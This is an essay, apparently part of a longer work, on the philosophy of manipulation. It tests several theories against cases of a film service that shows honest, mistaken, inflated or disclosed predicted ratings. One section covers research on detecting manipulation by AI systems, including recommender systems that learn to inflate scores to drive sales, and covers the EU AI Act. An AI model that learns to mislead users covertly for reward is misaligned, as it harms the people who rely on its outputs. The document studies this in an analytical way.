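Stating the exact amount would let Cara recover the real forecast, but she still couldn't tell how much seeing 4.5 had already changed her impression of the film. Susser and colleagues themselves doubt that notices are enough. People would need to understand who is influencing them, how and why, but notices tend to be too short to explain this or too long to take in.

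A problem for their account is that students who knew about the influence and had been told to resist it could not fully correct for it. Jongepier and Klenk suggest answering this by distinguishing kinds of awareness. Someone may know in the abstract that a service is influencing her but forget this while she is absorbed in using it. The influence could then remain hidden after it was disclosed, but disclosure would no longer be a reliable remedy for manipulation. Strudler's condition counts against calling the influence manipulation, because a number that sways even people who know about its effect does not depend on their being unaware of it.

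The seller's intention also matters. A seller who posts a notice but keeps the inflated score presumably expects the score to keep increasing film sales. If the seller expects this because users won't realize how much the score still affects them, the influence is covert in Susser and colleagues' sense, despite the notice.

### How the five cases come out

On this view, an honest prediction isn't manipulation, even if it's mistaken, as long as the service isn't counting on users not to notice how the prediction influences them. Cara doesn't know that the 4.5 is wrong, but the service doesn't know either, so nobody has hidden the error from her.

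Susser and colleagues would count the inflated prediction as a clear case of manipulation, and so would Belohrad and Whitfield. But Susser and colleagues would say the seller has succeeded only if the number affected Cara's decision, and we can't tell from her rating alone whether it did.

Disclosed inflation falls in between. Susser and colleagues allow that manipulation may come in degrees, and the degree here would depend on the notice. If a prominent notice states the amount of inflation, only the part of the influence that Cara can't detect stays hidden. Nearly everything stays hidden if the notice is a sentence deep in the terms of service, because few users will read it.

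On Susser and colleagues' account, learned inflation isn't manipulation at first, because nobody intends to influence Cara covertly. This is awkward for them, since one of their main worries about digital platforms is that automated systems can learn people's weaknesses and adapt to them. Their account does apply if the company discovers why its scores are so high and leaves the 4.5 on the screen under the same label because the score sells films. The company is then influencing Cara covertly and intentionally, as the inflating seller does.

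## The view that manipulation corrupts a person's response to reasons

Guilt trips and nagging happen in the open, so manipulation doesn't have to be secret. Many philosophers look instead at what an influence does to the target's reasoning. Some hold that a manipulator bypasses or damages someone's deliberation. Others defend the trickery account, on which a manipulator leads someone into a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or gets them to pay attention to the wrong things. On either view, we have to ask whether a displayed rating of 4.5 makes Cara think worse than she would have without it, and whether anyone meant it to.

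### Why "bypassing reason" is not enough

In the simplest version of this view, manipulation is influence that doesn't engage the target's reasoning. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) takes an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a dean has psychologists brainwash an easygoing academic into working harder, without her own judgement playing any part in the change.

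Most manipulation doesn't bypass reason. In Gorin's main counterexample, a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture at public appearances to attract religious voters. Some of them conclude that he is like them and vote for him. He has plausibly manipulated them, yet his plan depends on their reasoning, because it works only if they draw that conclusion. A seller who displays a rating of 4.5 also depends on Cara's reasoning, since she is supposed to conclude from the number that she would enjoy the film. If manipulation had to bypass reason, neither the candidate nor the seller would be manipulating anyone.

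The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a looser definition, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, condemns too much. It would include wearing a good suit to an interview, and asking a bully to imagine being the victim, at least when the request appeals more to feelings than to facts. It would probably also include an honest forecast, since some of the forecast's influence may come from merely seeing a number. Someone might reply that feelings can be reasons, but then we would need to know which appeals to feeling are manipulative, which is close to the question we started with.

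### Making deliberation worse

On more careful versions of this view, manipulation harms a person's deliberation. Jason Hanna (2015), whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, suggests that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of non-rational means that worsen deliberation. Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons. As a result, she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason.

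The interview suit is less of a problem for these accounts. Interviewers expect candidates to dress up and can allow for it, so the suit needn't worsen their judgement. The accounts can also explain how someone can manipulate people with true statements. Gorin describes a doctor whose ninety-year-old patient demands a treatment that he has already decided not to give her. He could say that 90 per cent of patients survive it, but he says instead that 10 per cent do not, and she "refuses" it. He has told her nothing false about the odds, but he has exploited a known bias to get a decision that goes against her own values.

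Renzo's definition also covers the case where the inflated score persuades Cara to watch film B and she loves it. She did what she had reason to do, but for a reason that the seller made up. Renzo adds that manipulators use people's own ability to reason for the manipulators' ends. The inflated score fits this description well, because the seller is counting on Cara to respond sensibly to what looks like evidence.

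However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "reasons" can mean several things. When Cara follows the 4.5, her reasoning is sound given her evidence and faulty only when judged by the facts. If we judged deliberation only by the person's own evidence, a convincing lie would not damage it. So these accounts can include deception only if they judge Cara's reasoning by the facts, or at least by what the seller believes the facts are.

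Gorin also describes manipulators who use only good reasons. Suppose someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months and spends the time giving you sensible advice and sound arguments to win your trust, but he has to leave the country before he can tell it. Gorin thinks he was manipulating you all along, although everything he said helped you reason better. A service could similarly display accurate forecasts for a year so that subscribers will believe the inflated ones it plans to introduce. Those who think manipulation corrupts a person's response to reasons can say that the accurate forecasts are manipulative because they are part of an attempt to mislead. But then the fault lies in the company's plan, not in any change in the subscribers' reasoning.

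### Trickery

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, makes the plan part of the definition. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. To act manipulatively is to try to move someone's levers away from those settings. A film service could try this in several ways:

| Lever | Ideal | An attempt to violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Beliefs are true, and people attend to the relevant ones | A seller reports a forecast of 4.5 when the forecast is 3.0 |
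| Desire | People most want what they believe they have most reason to do | A service uses a high score to tempt someone who has decided to go to bed |
| Emotion | Feelings suit the situation and draw attention to what matters | A countdown makes a viewer anxious about missing a film that will still be available tomorrow |

Claudia Mills had given a narrower account in 1995, in which a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Noggle thinks this leaves out manipulators who work on desires or emotions without offering reasons.

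Noggle holds that no method of influence is manipulative in itself. A vivid description of starving children can be honest moral persuasion if the speaker thinks the sadness it causes is appropriate. Likewise, displaying a forecast isn't manipulative if the service is trying to bring Cara's opinion closer to the truth. She isn't at fault for giving the forecast some weight, either, since by the earlier estimate a weight of about a fifth can be reasonable even after she has seen the film.

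A profit motive alone doesn't change this. If a company displays its real forecasts because satisfied subscribers keep paying, they are as informative as the same forecasts from a charity. Profit matters when it changes the number, as when a seller displays whatever score sells the most films. That score carries little or no information about Cara's taste and deserves hardly any weight, but she still gives it a fifth of the weight because she doesn't know how it was chosen. Her reasoning is blameless, but her opinion is probably less accurate than her own impression alone, and the seller is responsible for that.

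A service can also trick people with true numbers. Suppose it shows only forecasts of 4 stars or more and leaves the other films blank, hoping users will take a blank to mean "no data". Noggle would still call this manipulation, because he includes deliberately leaving out relevant information. His example is a charity that doesn't mention how much of each donation goes on overheads and salaries.

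Trickery accounts have more trouble explaining nagging and emotional blackmail, which needn't involve any false belief. Some philosophers therefore treat manipulation, or one kind of it, as pressure that falls short of coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and King (1986), whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, describe a patient who takes a drug because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle (2020) argues that such pressure works only if people act against their own better judgement, so both pressure and trickery are attempts to get someone to make a mistake. The pressure account hardly applies to a displayed number. Cara can give film B two stars without upsetting anyone, and the site won't ask her again. The site would be pressuring her if it kept asking "Are you sure?" until she raised her rating.

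### Does anchoring add anything to the lie?

"We think you would give this 4.5 stars" is a statement about the seller's forecast, and in the inflated case it is false. In his 2025 book, *Manipulation*, Sunstein quotes a definition of a lie as a statement made by someone who doesn't believe it, with the intention that someone else will believe it. The inflated prediction fits this definition, so the seller has lied to Cara.

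Philosophers disagree about whether lying is a form of manipulation. Noggle says it is. Barnhill's workshop draft, *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, builds on his account but excludes plain lying. She concedes that the exclusion looks ad hoc, and suggests that lying is common and distinctive enough to have its own concept. On her view, the inflated score is manipulative only if something other than the lie makes it so.

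Anchoring might be that extra element. To consider it separately, suppose that instead of a forecast, the seller puts a true notice, "Your subscription renews in 5 days", right beside the rating box, hoping that the 5 will pull ratings upwards. This might not work, since irrelevant numbers anchor people less dependably than relevant ones. But Noggle would count it as manipulation by red herring, because the seller is trying to get an irrelevant number to affect Cara's judgement.

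Barnhill's examples support the same verdict. If you bake cookies before showing your house so that the smell will make buyers keener, you manipulate them, but a bakery that puts fresh cookies by an open window doesn't manipulate passers-by. The smell is an acceptable reason to buy cookies but a poor reason to buy a house. The number of days until a subscription renews is an even worse reason to give a film a higher rating.

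When the seller does lie, we can roughly estimate how much anchoring adds. Suppose Cara has just watched the film, believes that 4.5 is a real forecast, and gives it the reasonable weight of 0.21. The number is 1.5 stars too high, so it raises her rating by 0.21 × 1.5 = 0.32 stars. The slope from the joke experiment implies a rise of 0.35 × 1.5 = 0.53 stars, which is 0.21 stars more than her belief in the lie would justify. But the slope from the television study with real forecasts implies a rise of only 0.17 × 1.5 = 0.26 stars. People in that study moved no further than sensible viewers who trusted the system would have, so anchoring may have added nothing. We can't tell from these figures whether it did, because people may move by a reasonable amount without reasoning their way there.

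Anchoring may also make the lie harder to undo, because some of the effect of an inflated score could remain after a correction. If Cara learns that the real forecast was 3.0, she can immediately stop believing the false one. But the students in the phone-book experiment could not fully correct for the ID number even when they knew it might have influenced them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sophie Gibert (2023) argues instead that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. This seems plausible for the inflated score, since Cara can complain that the seller lied to her for money. It is harder to apply to the renewal notice, because Cara has no obvious right not to see a true number beside a rating box. Gibert would have to identify another right or accept that the seller did nothing wrong, which isn't absurd when so little is at stake.

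### Whose standard counts?

Noggle's definition refers to ideal settings, but people disagree about what these are. He therefore judges an act by what the influencer considers ideal for the target. This makes manipulation like lying, since whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. It also means that anyone who acts manipulatively is in a position to know it. Hanna defends an objective standard instead.

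Whether the mistaken prediction is manipulative depends on which standard we choose. The service believes that Cara would give the film 4.5, so by its own standard it is moving her towards the truth. Noggle says that a sincere advertiser doesn't act manipulatively, just as someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat doesn't lie. By an objective standard, the service has led Cara into a false belief. If manipulation requires only an intention to influence her, not to mislead her, then the service has manipulated her without knowing it. Hanna accepts that people can manipulate others without being to blame. But his definition might not count the service as manipulative, because displaying a sincere prediction isn't obviously a non-rational means of influence.

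The two standards can also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose the seller inflates the score to 4.5, which happens to be the rating Cara would really give the film. By the objective standard, the seller has given her an accurate idea of how much she will like it, although she has a false belief about the forecast. By Noggle's standard, the seller has acted manipulatively, just as a lie that happens to be true is still a lie. His standard gives the more sensible result both here and in the case of the mistaken prediction.

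But Noggle's account can also fail to classify people as manipulators when it should. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, imagines an agent, Egon, who values only his own desires and sincerely thinks that other people's beliefs and feelings are ideal when they serve him. Whatever Egon does to others for his own benefit, he never leads them away from what he considers ideal, so on Noggle's account he never manipulates them. Werner objects that the more self-serving someone's idea of other people's good is, the less likely that person is to count as manipulative on this account, when one would expect the reverse.

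A sales manager might resemble a mild version of Egon if he has persuaded himself that customers are happiest when they believe whatever makes them buy. He knows that the forecast is 3.0 but displays 4.5, and thinks he is doing Cara a favour. Noggle could reply that the manager still believes the number is false, and that beliefs ought to be true. But the manager doesn't accept that ideal for his customers, so the reply relies on an objective standard, at least for beliefs.

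Werner also argues that Noggle's account gives too little guidance to people who want to avoid manipulating others. They are supposed to ask what would be ideal for the other person, but also to rely on their own ideals. A film lover who runs a streaming service might think that everyone ought to see more silent films. The account doesn't settle whether he should consider what Cara would enjoy or what he thinks she ought to enjoy.

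According to Werner, Noggle later proposed using both standards, the influencer's for blaming individuals and an objective one for public policy. This would work well for regulating companies, because a regulator could compare the stored forecast with the displayed number without knowing what any manager believed. Werner replies that nothing in the proposal connects the two standards, so "manipulation" could come to mean different things in ethics and in policy. Werner doesn't favour a purely objective standard either, because it would imply that I can manipulate you by moving you towards an attitude that we both sincerely consider ideal, even after careful thought. Cara and the service are in a similar position when the service makes an honest mistake.

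### Barnhill's condition about self-interest

Werner finds mixed accounts such as Barnhill's more promising. Barnhill keeps the manipulator's ideals but adds that the target must fall short of them in a way that typically isn't in her self-interest, or probably isn't in the present context. She added this condition because of an invented case in which an adviser urges President Bush to invade a country by saying it will help him win re-election. The adviser knows this is too selfish a motive for war, but he seems to be giving political advice, however bad, rather than manipulating the president.

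The word "typically" allows Barnhill to say that someone can benefit from manipulation. In one of her examples, a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take his heart medicine. He is better off for taking it, but Barnhill thinks the nurse has manipulated him.

The inflated prediction meets Barnhill's condition even if Cara happens to love the film, because choosing films by false scores typically wastes people's evenings. The rating Cara submits afterwards is a more doubtful case, because an extra half star does her little harm beyond slightly worse recommendations. Much of the harm may fall on other viewers, whose predicted ratings rise because of hers, but Barnhill's condition does not count harm to them.

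### Sunstein's right against manipulation

Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls a statement or action manipulative if it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. The word "sufficiently" matters because an honest forecast gives Cara something relevant to think about, and so can pass the test even if the number also influences her in a way that bypasses her reasoning. The inflated score is harder to classify because Cara does reflect on it, much as the voters in Gorin's example reflected on the candidate's speeches.

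Sunstein's later work fits the inflated score better. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, a summary of his 2025 book, he describes manipulation as trickery that prevents people from exercising their capacity for deliberation, and he counts hiding crucial information as an example. The seller hides the real forecast, which is the information Cara most needs. Sunstein doubts that any single definition covers everything we call manipulation, and he offers two accounts in the book.

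Sunstein objects to manipulation on two grounds. It fails to respect people's autonomy and dignity, and it may lead them to choices that benefit the manipulator at their expense. In *Manipulation As Theft* (2022), he defends the second objection by arguing that people are likely to know things about their own lives that outsiders don't. The MovieLens study supports this for films, since members' guesses predicted their later ratings better than the site's forecasts did. A seller who inflates a score tries to override Cara's knowledge with a number the seller doesn't believe.

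In the chapter *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) argues that we should recognise a moral right against manipulation now. He is more cautious about a legal right, because a law could easily be too vague or too broad. He would start by banning the most egregious practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time, because he thinks some manipulators are in effect thieves.

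The moral right would give Cara a complaint against the seller who inflates a score, and perhaps against the one who places the renewal notice. Legislators who followed Sunstein's advice would probably start with unwanted subscriptions, since these usually cost more than a disappointing film. If they regulated displayed ratings, they could require any number labeled as a prediction to be the system's actual forecast. Regulators could enforce this rule without proving that the number changed anyone's rating or why the company chose it. The rule would still allow a service to display only its high forecasts.

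### Applying the accounts to the five cases

The honest prediction isn't manipulation on any of these accounts, unless the service has a further plan, such as building trust so that it can deceive users later.

The mistaken prediction may count as manipulation by an objective standard, but not by the influencer's standard. Sunstein distinguishes inadvertent falsehoods from lies, though he allows that the speaker may be reckless or negligent.

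Noggle, Mills and Renzo would all count the inflated prediction as manipulation. Barnhill would call it a lie, but would count it as manipulation too only if the seller was also exploiting a weakness such as anchoring.

The trickery accounts disagree about inflation that the seller discloses. On Mills's definition, a seller who gives clear notice no longer manipulates Cara, because the bad reason is no longer disguised. On Noggle's, it depends on why the seller still inflates the score. If the seller expects the 4.5 to raise ratings and sales even among people who have read the notice, it is still trying to give them an opinion that it considers too high. Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" for measuring how manipulative an influence is. Here the disclosure is real, so a researcher could compare how much the score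 influences people with and without the notice. Any influence that disappeared when people saw the notice would have depended on concealment, and the rest could be anchoring.

Learned inflation isn't manipulation on Noggle's account, because nobody is trying to lead Cara astray. Hanna and Renzo also require intention, so an objective standard doesn't by itself change the verdict. Marcia Baron requires less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as saying that someone can manipulate people by aiming to get them to do what he wants and being reckless about how he does it. A company comes close to this if it trains a system to maximise sales, labels the resulting scores as predictions, and never checks whether they predict anything.

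## The view that manipulation is indifference to the other person's reasons

A company that never checks what its scores predict might not be trying to mislead Cara, but Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks it may still be manipulating her, because her reasons for watching a film played no part in its choice of score. In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, Klenk (2023) defines manipulation as influence that someone wants to be effective but hasn't chosen for its power to reveal reasons to the other person. For example, a politician puts foreign-looking people in an advertisement to stir up racial hatred, not to show voters a reason to support him.

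Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, compares this to bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense. Unlike a liar, who wants you to believe something false, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Similarly, a seller can display whatever score sells the most films without wanting Cara to be wrong about the films.

On Klenk's account, an influence reveals reasons if it makes someone more likely to do what she has reason to do, because she recognises those reasons. Arguments can do this, but so can pictures and displays of emotion. A bare forecast of 3.0 probably counts too, since it gives Cara evidence that she would enjoy something else more. It doesn't explain why, though, so a service that followed Klenk's ideal might also show her which of her past ratings led to the forecast.

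### Why neither secrecy nor trickery is necessary

Klenk's examples of open manipulation, such as the father's guilt trip and the adverts for baby products, have already come up as objections to the hidden-influence view. He adds a practical worry in *(Online) manipulation*. If influence stops being manipulation once the target notices it, lawmakers can fight manipulation by teaching the public to be more alert, which is often easier politically than disciplining companies. Klenk thinks this puts the burden on the wrong people. But accepting the definition doesn't commit lawmakers to that policy, and people can learn to lock their doors without burglary becoming their fault. The counterexamples are therefore the stronger objection.

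Klenk argues against the trickery account with cases in which the manipulator doesn't seem to want to give anyone faulty beliefs, desires or emotions. A husband who cooks horribly tells his wife to eat the food or he will hurt himself. A cafeteria manager who wants students to eat well puts healthy food where they will take more of it, and if they choose without thinking, that is only a side effect. A politician who doesn't care about the environment discovers that voters do, so she gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election. Klenk thinks she has manipulated the voters, even though they responded sensibly to sound arguments.

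The politician is not as clear an example as he needs. Her voters presumably also came to believe that she cared about the environment, and Noggle could call that trickery. If she had admitted that she was only after votes, it would be much less clear that she was manipulating anyone. The cafeteria manager is harder for Noggle to explain, but only if we agree that arranging the food is manipulation.

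### A score that happens to be right

Klenk's account has a distinctive implication for sellers. Suppose a seller finds that films sell best with a score of 4.5, and displays 4.5 beside all of them. For one of these films, the system's real forecast for Cara happens to be 4.5. An honest service would have shown her the same number, but the two would part ways if the forecast were different:

| | Shown if the forecast is 4.5 | Shown if the forecast is 3.0 |
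|---|---|---|
| Service that displays its forecasts | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Seller that displays whatever sells most | 4.5 | 4.5 |

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk asks whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if the one they used had not revealed reasons to the target. The honest service would have shown a different number if 4.5 had been a bad guide to Cara's taste. The seller would have shown 4.5 anyway, so by this test he has manipulated her even if she watches the film and loves it. Klenk accepts this result and points out that a deceiver can also accidentally make someone believe something true.

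The result is also plausible because Cara can't learn anything about the film from a number that would have been 4.5 whatever the forecast, just as she can't learn the time from a stopped clock, even when it is right. The seller can't take credit for the number being right, because that was luck.

Noggle's account can yield the same verdict when the label reads "we think you would give this 4.5 stars", because the seller is then misreporting what he thinks. If the screen shows only "4.5" and the seller has never looked at the forecast, Klenk's account still applies easily, but Noggle's is harder to apply. The seller has no opinion about whether the number is right, so it is hard to say that he is trying to lead Cara away from the truth.

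### Does this make most selling manipulative?

Sellers choose packaging, music and cover pictures because they work, and few ask whether a cover picture helps the buyer see her reasons. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk concedes that very many economic interactions will count as manipulative on his account, but he replies that "manipulative" needn't be a criticism. Parents manipulate small children in his sense when they simply want the children to get dressed, often without doing anything wrong.

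This reply is consistent, but it makes the label less useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people usually call an influence manipulation partly to condemn it, and that anyone who defines manipulation in morally neutral terms must still explain what makes some of it wrong. If an inflated score and an attractive cover picture are both manipulative, Cara needs another reason to object to the score.

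Klenk offers a partial answer in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, where he suggests that manipulation is wrong when it breaks norms that call for persuasion in a particular context. Lovers who charm each other break no such norm. When a service labels a number as its forecast, people expect evidence, whereas nobody expects a cover picture to be a fair sample of the film. Klenk's suggestion seems to distinguish these cases correctly, although the verdict on the forecast now depends largely on its label.

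A more troubling case is the company that displays its real forecasts only because accurate ones keep subscribers paying. Like the politician with the good arguments, it gives people reasons because doing so benefits it. If she is manipulating her voters, the company seems to be manipulating its subscribers, which is hard to believe when it reports every number honestly. Klenk does allow for commercial motives, and says that a marketer who puts up a poster describing the actual benefits of a medicine isn't manipulative, even if he doesn't care about its readers' aims. Klenk also tentatively suggests that the motive to reveal reasons needn't be the main one, so long as it would lead the influencer to choose the same method across a range of circumstances.

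That helps a company that would keep its forecasts honest through a bad year, but not one that would start inflating them as soon as doing so became slightly more profitable. Calling the second company a manipulator while its forecasts are still accurate condemns it for something it hasn't done. It would be more natural to call it untrustworthy. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) himself says that avoiding an overly broad category "remains a key challenge", though he is writing about generative AI.

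Another critic, Ulrik Franke, connects the account with positive liberty, on which freedom means governing oneself well and not just being left alone. The traditional fear about positive liberty is that someone who claims to know what you would rationally choose will push you into choosing it. In *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency*, Klenk (2024) denies that his view is aligned with positive liberty and says that, even if it is, it does not carry this risk. He seems to be right about the risk, at least for film ratings, because a service can show Cara evidence about a film without deciding which film she ought to watch.

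### Is carelessness enough?

Klenk called manipulators "careless" in his early papers but later replaced the word with "indifferent", because readers pictured someone lazy. Manipulators are often patient and cunning. A seller may spend months testing different scores to find the one that sells best, without caring whether it informs buyers.

One might still object that indifference is too mild a fault, and that a manipulator must have some aim. Klenk does require a purpose, since he excludes purely accidental influence, but he doesn't require a wish to harm or mislead. This suits markets, where sellers mostly pursue their own profit rather than trying to hurt anyone. His view also sensibly implies that people who pester others with good arguments aren't manipulating them. They may be tiresome, but they are trying to reveal reasons.

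Whether indifference is enough for blame is a separate question. A driver who doesn't check her mirror is at fault even if she hits nobody, but less so than one who aims at a pedestrian. Similarly, a seller who never checks his scores seems less blameworthy than one who knows the forecast is 3.0 and hides it, although both manipulate on Klenk's account.

### When nobody meant it

So far the influencer has been a person with motives, but in learned inflation nobody chose the score, so there may be no motive to judge.

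Klenk handles this by replacing intentions with functions. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he describes subscriptions that are easy to start and hard to cancel. The design's function is to lock customers in, which explains why it exists even if no one planned it. He says the same of YouTube's "watch next" recommendations. Their function is to keep people watching, and nothing requires them to show people reasons for watching. The learned 4.5 fits this pattern because it stays on the screen as long as it sells, even if it is useless as a forecast.

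The functional reading also avoids counting honest predictions as manipulative. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk wonders whether machines can aim to reveal reasons, given how little most of them grasp about what a reason is. If they can't, and if avoiding manipulation requires such an aim, every number a recommender system produces would be manipulative, including an accurate 3.0. But a system can have the function of informing people without understanding what it does, as a thermometer does. A recommender system's score has this function if engineers trained the system to match people's ratings and the company displays the score for that reason.

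In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) considers what it takes to be manipulated, as opposed to acting manipulatively. Klenk proposes that someone's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way, whoever or whatever caused it. Cara might then be manipulated without a manipulator, provided that the false label wrongs her. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt treat manipulation by systems that maximise engagement as an emergent phenomenon, which nobody can trace to one agent's intentions. In the same volume, Pepp and colleagues consider speaking as if machines could manipulate us, even if they don't literally do so.

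### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

These proposals don't explain how to find out whether a real system manipulates its users. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, the computer scientists Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) identify four features that definitions of manipulation draw on and ask how each could be measured, without settling on a definition. They also remark that the 2013 anchoring article uses "manipulation" for the effect of showing inflated ratings, and that a recommender algorithm usually can't control the ratings shown. A system could therefore learn to inflate ratings only if a company let it set the displayed number as well as choose the films.

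A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. A researcher can look for incentives by drawing a causal diagram with the system's decisions at one end and its reward at the other. If a path between them runs through some fact about the user, the system has an incentive to control that fact. In Cara's case, the displayed score affects how much she expects to like the film, which affects whether she buys it, and the system's reward measures purchases. Drawing the diagram requires knowledge of the whole training set-up, and it can be unclear what should count as a separate item in the diagram. An incentive also does not prove that the system acts on it, because the system may have had too little data or training to learn that high scores increase sales.

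Intent is supposed to separate systems that reliably act on an incentive from those that do so by chance. Carroll and colleagues ascribe intent to a system if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about minds or moral status, and they stress that designers remain responsible for what they build. They admit that there is no agreed way to tell whether a system is planning, but they describe some candidate tests.

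Suppose the system has tried four scores for film B and recorded these invented sales:

| Score shown | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases per 100 viewers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

It now shows 4.5 to everyone. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say a system intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to serve its objective better. Displaying 4.5 meets all three conditions. Ashton's definition is about results. To intend a result, a system must have alternatives, be able to observe the result, foresee that its action will cause it, and benefit from it. The system arguably intends a sale, since it records purchases and uses the score to predict them. But it doesn't intend Cara to have a false belief, because it has no information about what she believes.

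Another test, based on work by Kenton and colleagues, is to change how the world responds to the system and see whether it adapts. Researchers could run the system on simulated customers who distrust any score above 4. If it switched to a lower score once showing 4.5 stopped producing sales, it had not inflated the score by accident. But a simple program that keeps a table of average sales would also pass this test, and such a program hardly seems to plan anything.

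So a trained system can have intent in a thin sense and the company has it in the ordinary sense, both directed at sales. Neither has to intend to mislead Cara, and combining their intentions doesn't create an intention to mislead her, so the verdict on learned inflation is unchanged under accounts that require one. Carroll and colleagues see a problem with dropping intent altogether, because a system that tried a score of 4.5 once, at random, would then count as manipulative if the score happened to be covert, harmful and good for sales. Klenk's appeal to function avoids this problem, since the score's effect on sales doesn't explain why a random trial put it on the screen.

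Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking them about it may give unreliable answers, because they may be mistaken about the system and the question itself may lead them to agree that it influenced them. Researchers could instead test how well viewers understand the score, for example by asking them to predict what number the system would show in different circumstances. Many Netflix users mistook a personal forecast for an average and would have done badly on such a test. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness. In their view, people who know about an influence are persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. Zaire, in Klenk's example, fits neither category, because she knows why she sees the adverts and doesn't welcome them, but is hardly coerced.

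Measuring harm means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and the result depends on which alternative is used. Cara's evening could be worse than it would have been if she had seen the real forecast, seen no score, or used another service. Someone must also decide what counts as worse. For a single film this is fairly easy, because Cara can say whether she would rather have watched something else. It becomes a political question when a news service changes people's opinions.

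Outsiders can rarely measure this on a commercial service, because companies keep their systems private and are reluctant to publish evidence of manipulation. But an inflated score is one of the easier things to audit, because it differs from the stored forecast.

### The European Union's prohibition

Lawmakers have also had to decide how to treat intention. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The prohibition applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

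The words "or the effect" mean that a company can't escape the Act's ban merely by showing that it never aimed to distort anyone's behaviour. The preamble adds that the company needn't have intended the harm. But the word "purposefully" suggests that intent matters, so it is arguable whether the ban covers a technique that a system learned unprompted. The preamble also says that common and legitimate commercial practices, including advertising that complies with the law, are not in themselves manipulative.

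An inflated film rating could meet parts of this test, because it is deceptive and could lead Cara to buy a film she would otherwise have skipped. But a wasted evening and the price of a film are hardly significant harm, so the prohibition probably doesn't apply. It would be much more likely to apply to an inflated score for a loan or a medical treatment, because a small influence on someone's choice could lead them to lose their savings or harm their health.

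### Verdicts on Cara's five screens

On Klenk's account, an honest prediction of 3.0 is not manipulation if the service displays it because that is its forecast. The case is doubtful if the company displays its real forecast now but would inflate it as soon as doing so became profitable.

The mistaken prediction isn't manipulation on his 2023 version of the view, which doesn't count a failed attempt to reveal reasons as manipulation. *Interpersonal Manipulation* is less clear, because it also requires that the chosen method be one that would actually reveal reasons, and a wrong 4.5 doesn't reveal any. The service meets this requirement if its method is displaying forecasts, which are usually informative, but not if its method is displaying this particular number. The 2023 version is preferable because it doesn't count an honest error as manipulation.

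The inflated prediction is manipulation, and would be even if the 4.5 turned out to match Cara's taste.

Raising the score is still manipulation when the seller discloses it, because the seller still does it only to sell more films. Disclosure may make the manipulation less wrong if the notice lets Cara work out the real forecast. But the notice also influences users, and Klenk's 2023 paper is about this kind of influence. A company that words its notice to satisfy a regulator or look trustworthy, without caring whether users learn anything from it, is also manipulating them with the notice. Klenk cites research by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues in which telling people that an advert was personalised did not significantly change their decisions, so a company that wants to inform users has to do more than post an accurate notice.

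Learned inflation is the case where Klenk's account differs most from those that require an intention to hide or mislead. If function can stand in for intention, the 4.5 rating is manipulative as soon as it appears on the screen, even if no one at the company knows about it yet. A person is to blame only if they knew about the inflation or should have checked for it.

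## The view that manipulation takes away control of one's own preferences

On Klenk's account, whether a score manipulates someone depends on why it is on the screen. Other philosophers are more concerned with whether the person looking at it still controls her own preferences. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz holds that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves someone's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

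This view fits displayed predictions well. A seller who shows Cara a predicted rating of 4.5 stars for film B takes no film away from her, and she can still give it any rating she likes. If something has gone wrong, it is in how she came to like the film as much as she does.

But plenty of things affect how much she likes it, including her friends' opinions, and we don't say that they all pervert her preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that an account of autonomy is incomplete if it merely stipulates that certain influences "pervert" a person's reasoning, because it leaves unexplained why those influences threaten self-government and others don't. Theories of autonomy try to explain this, and three of them supply tests that we can run on Cara's rating. Suppose that the 4.5 raises it from 3.0 to 3.5, and that she really does like the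 film half a star more. (Whether anchoring changes liking at all is a separate question.)

### Three tests of whether a preference is one's own

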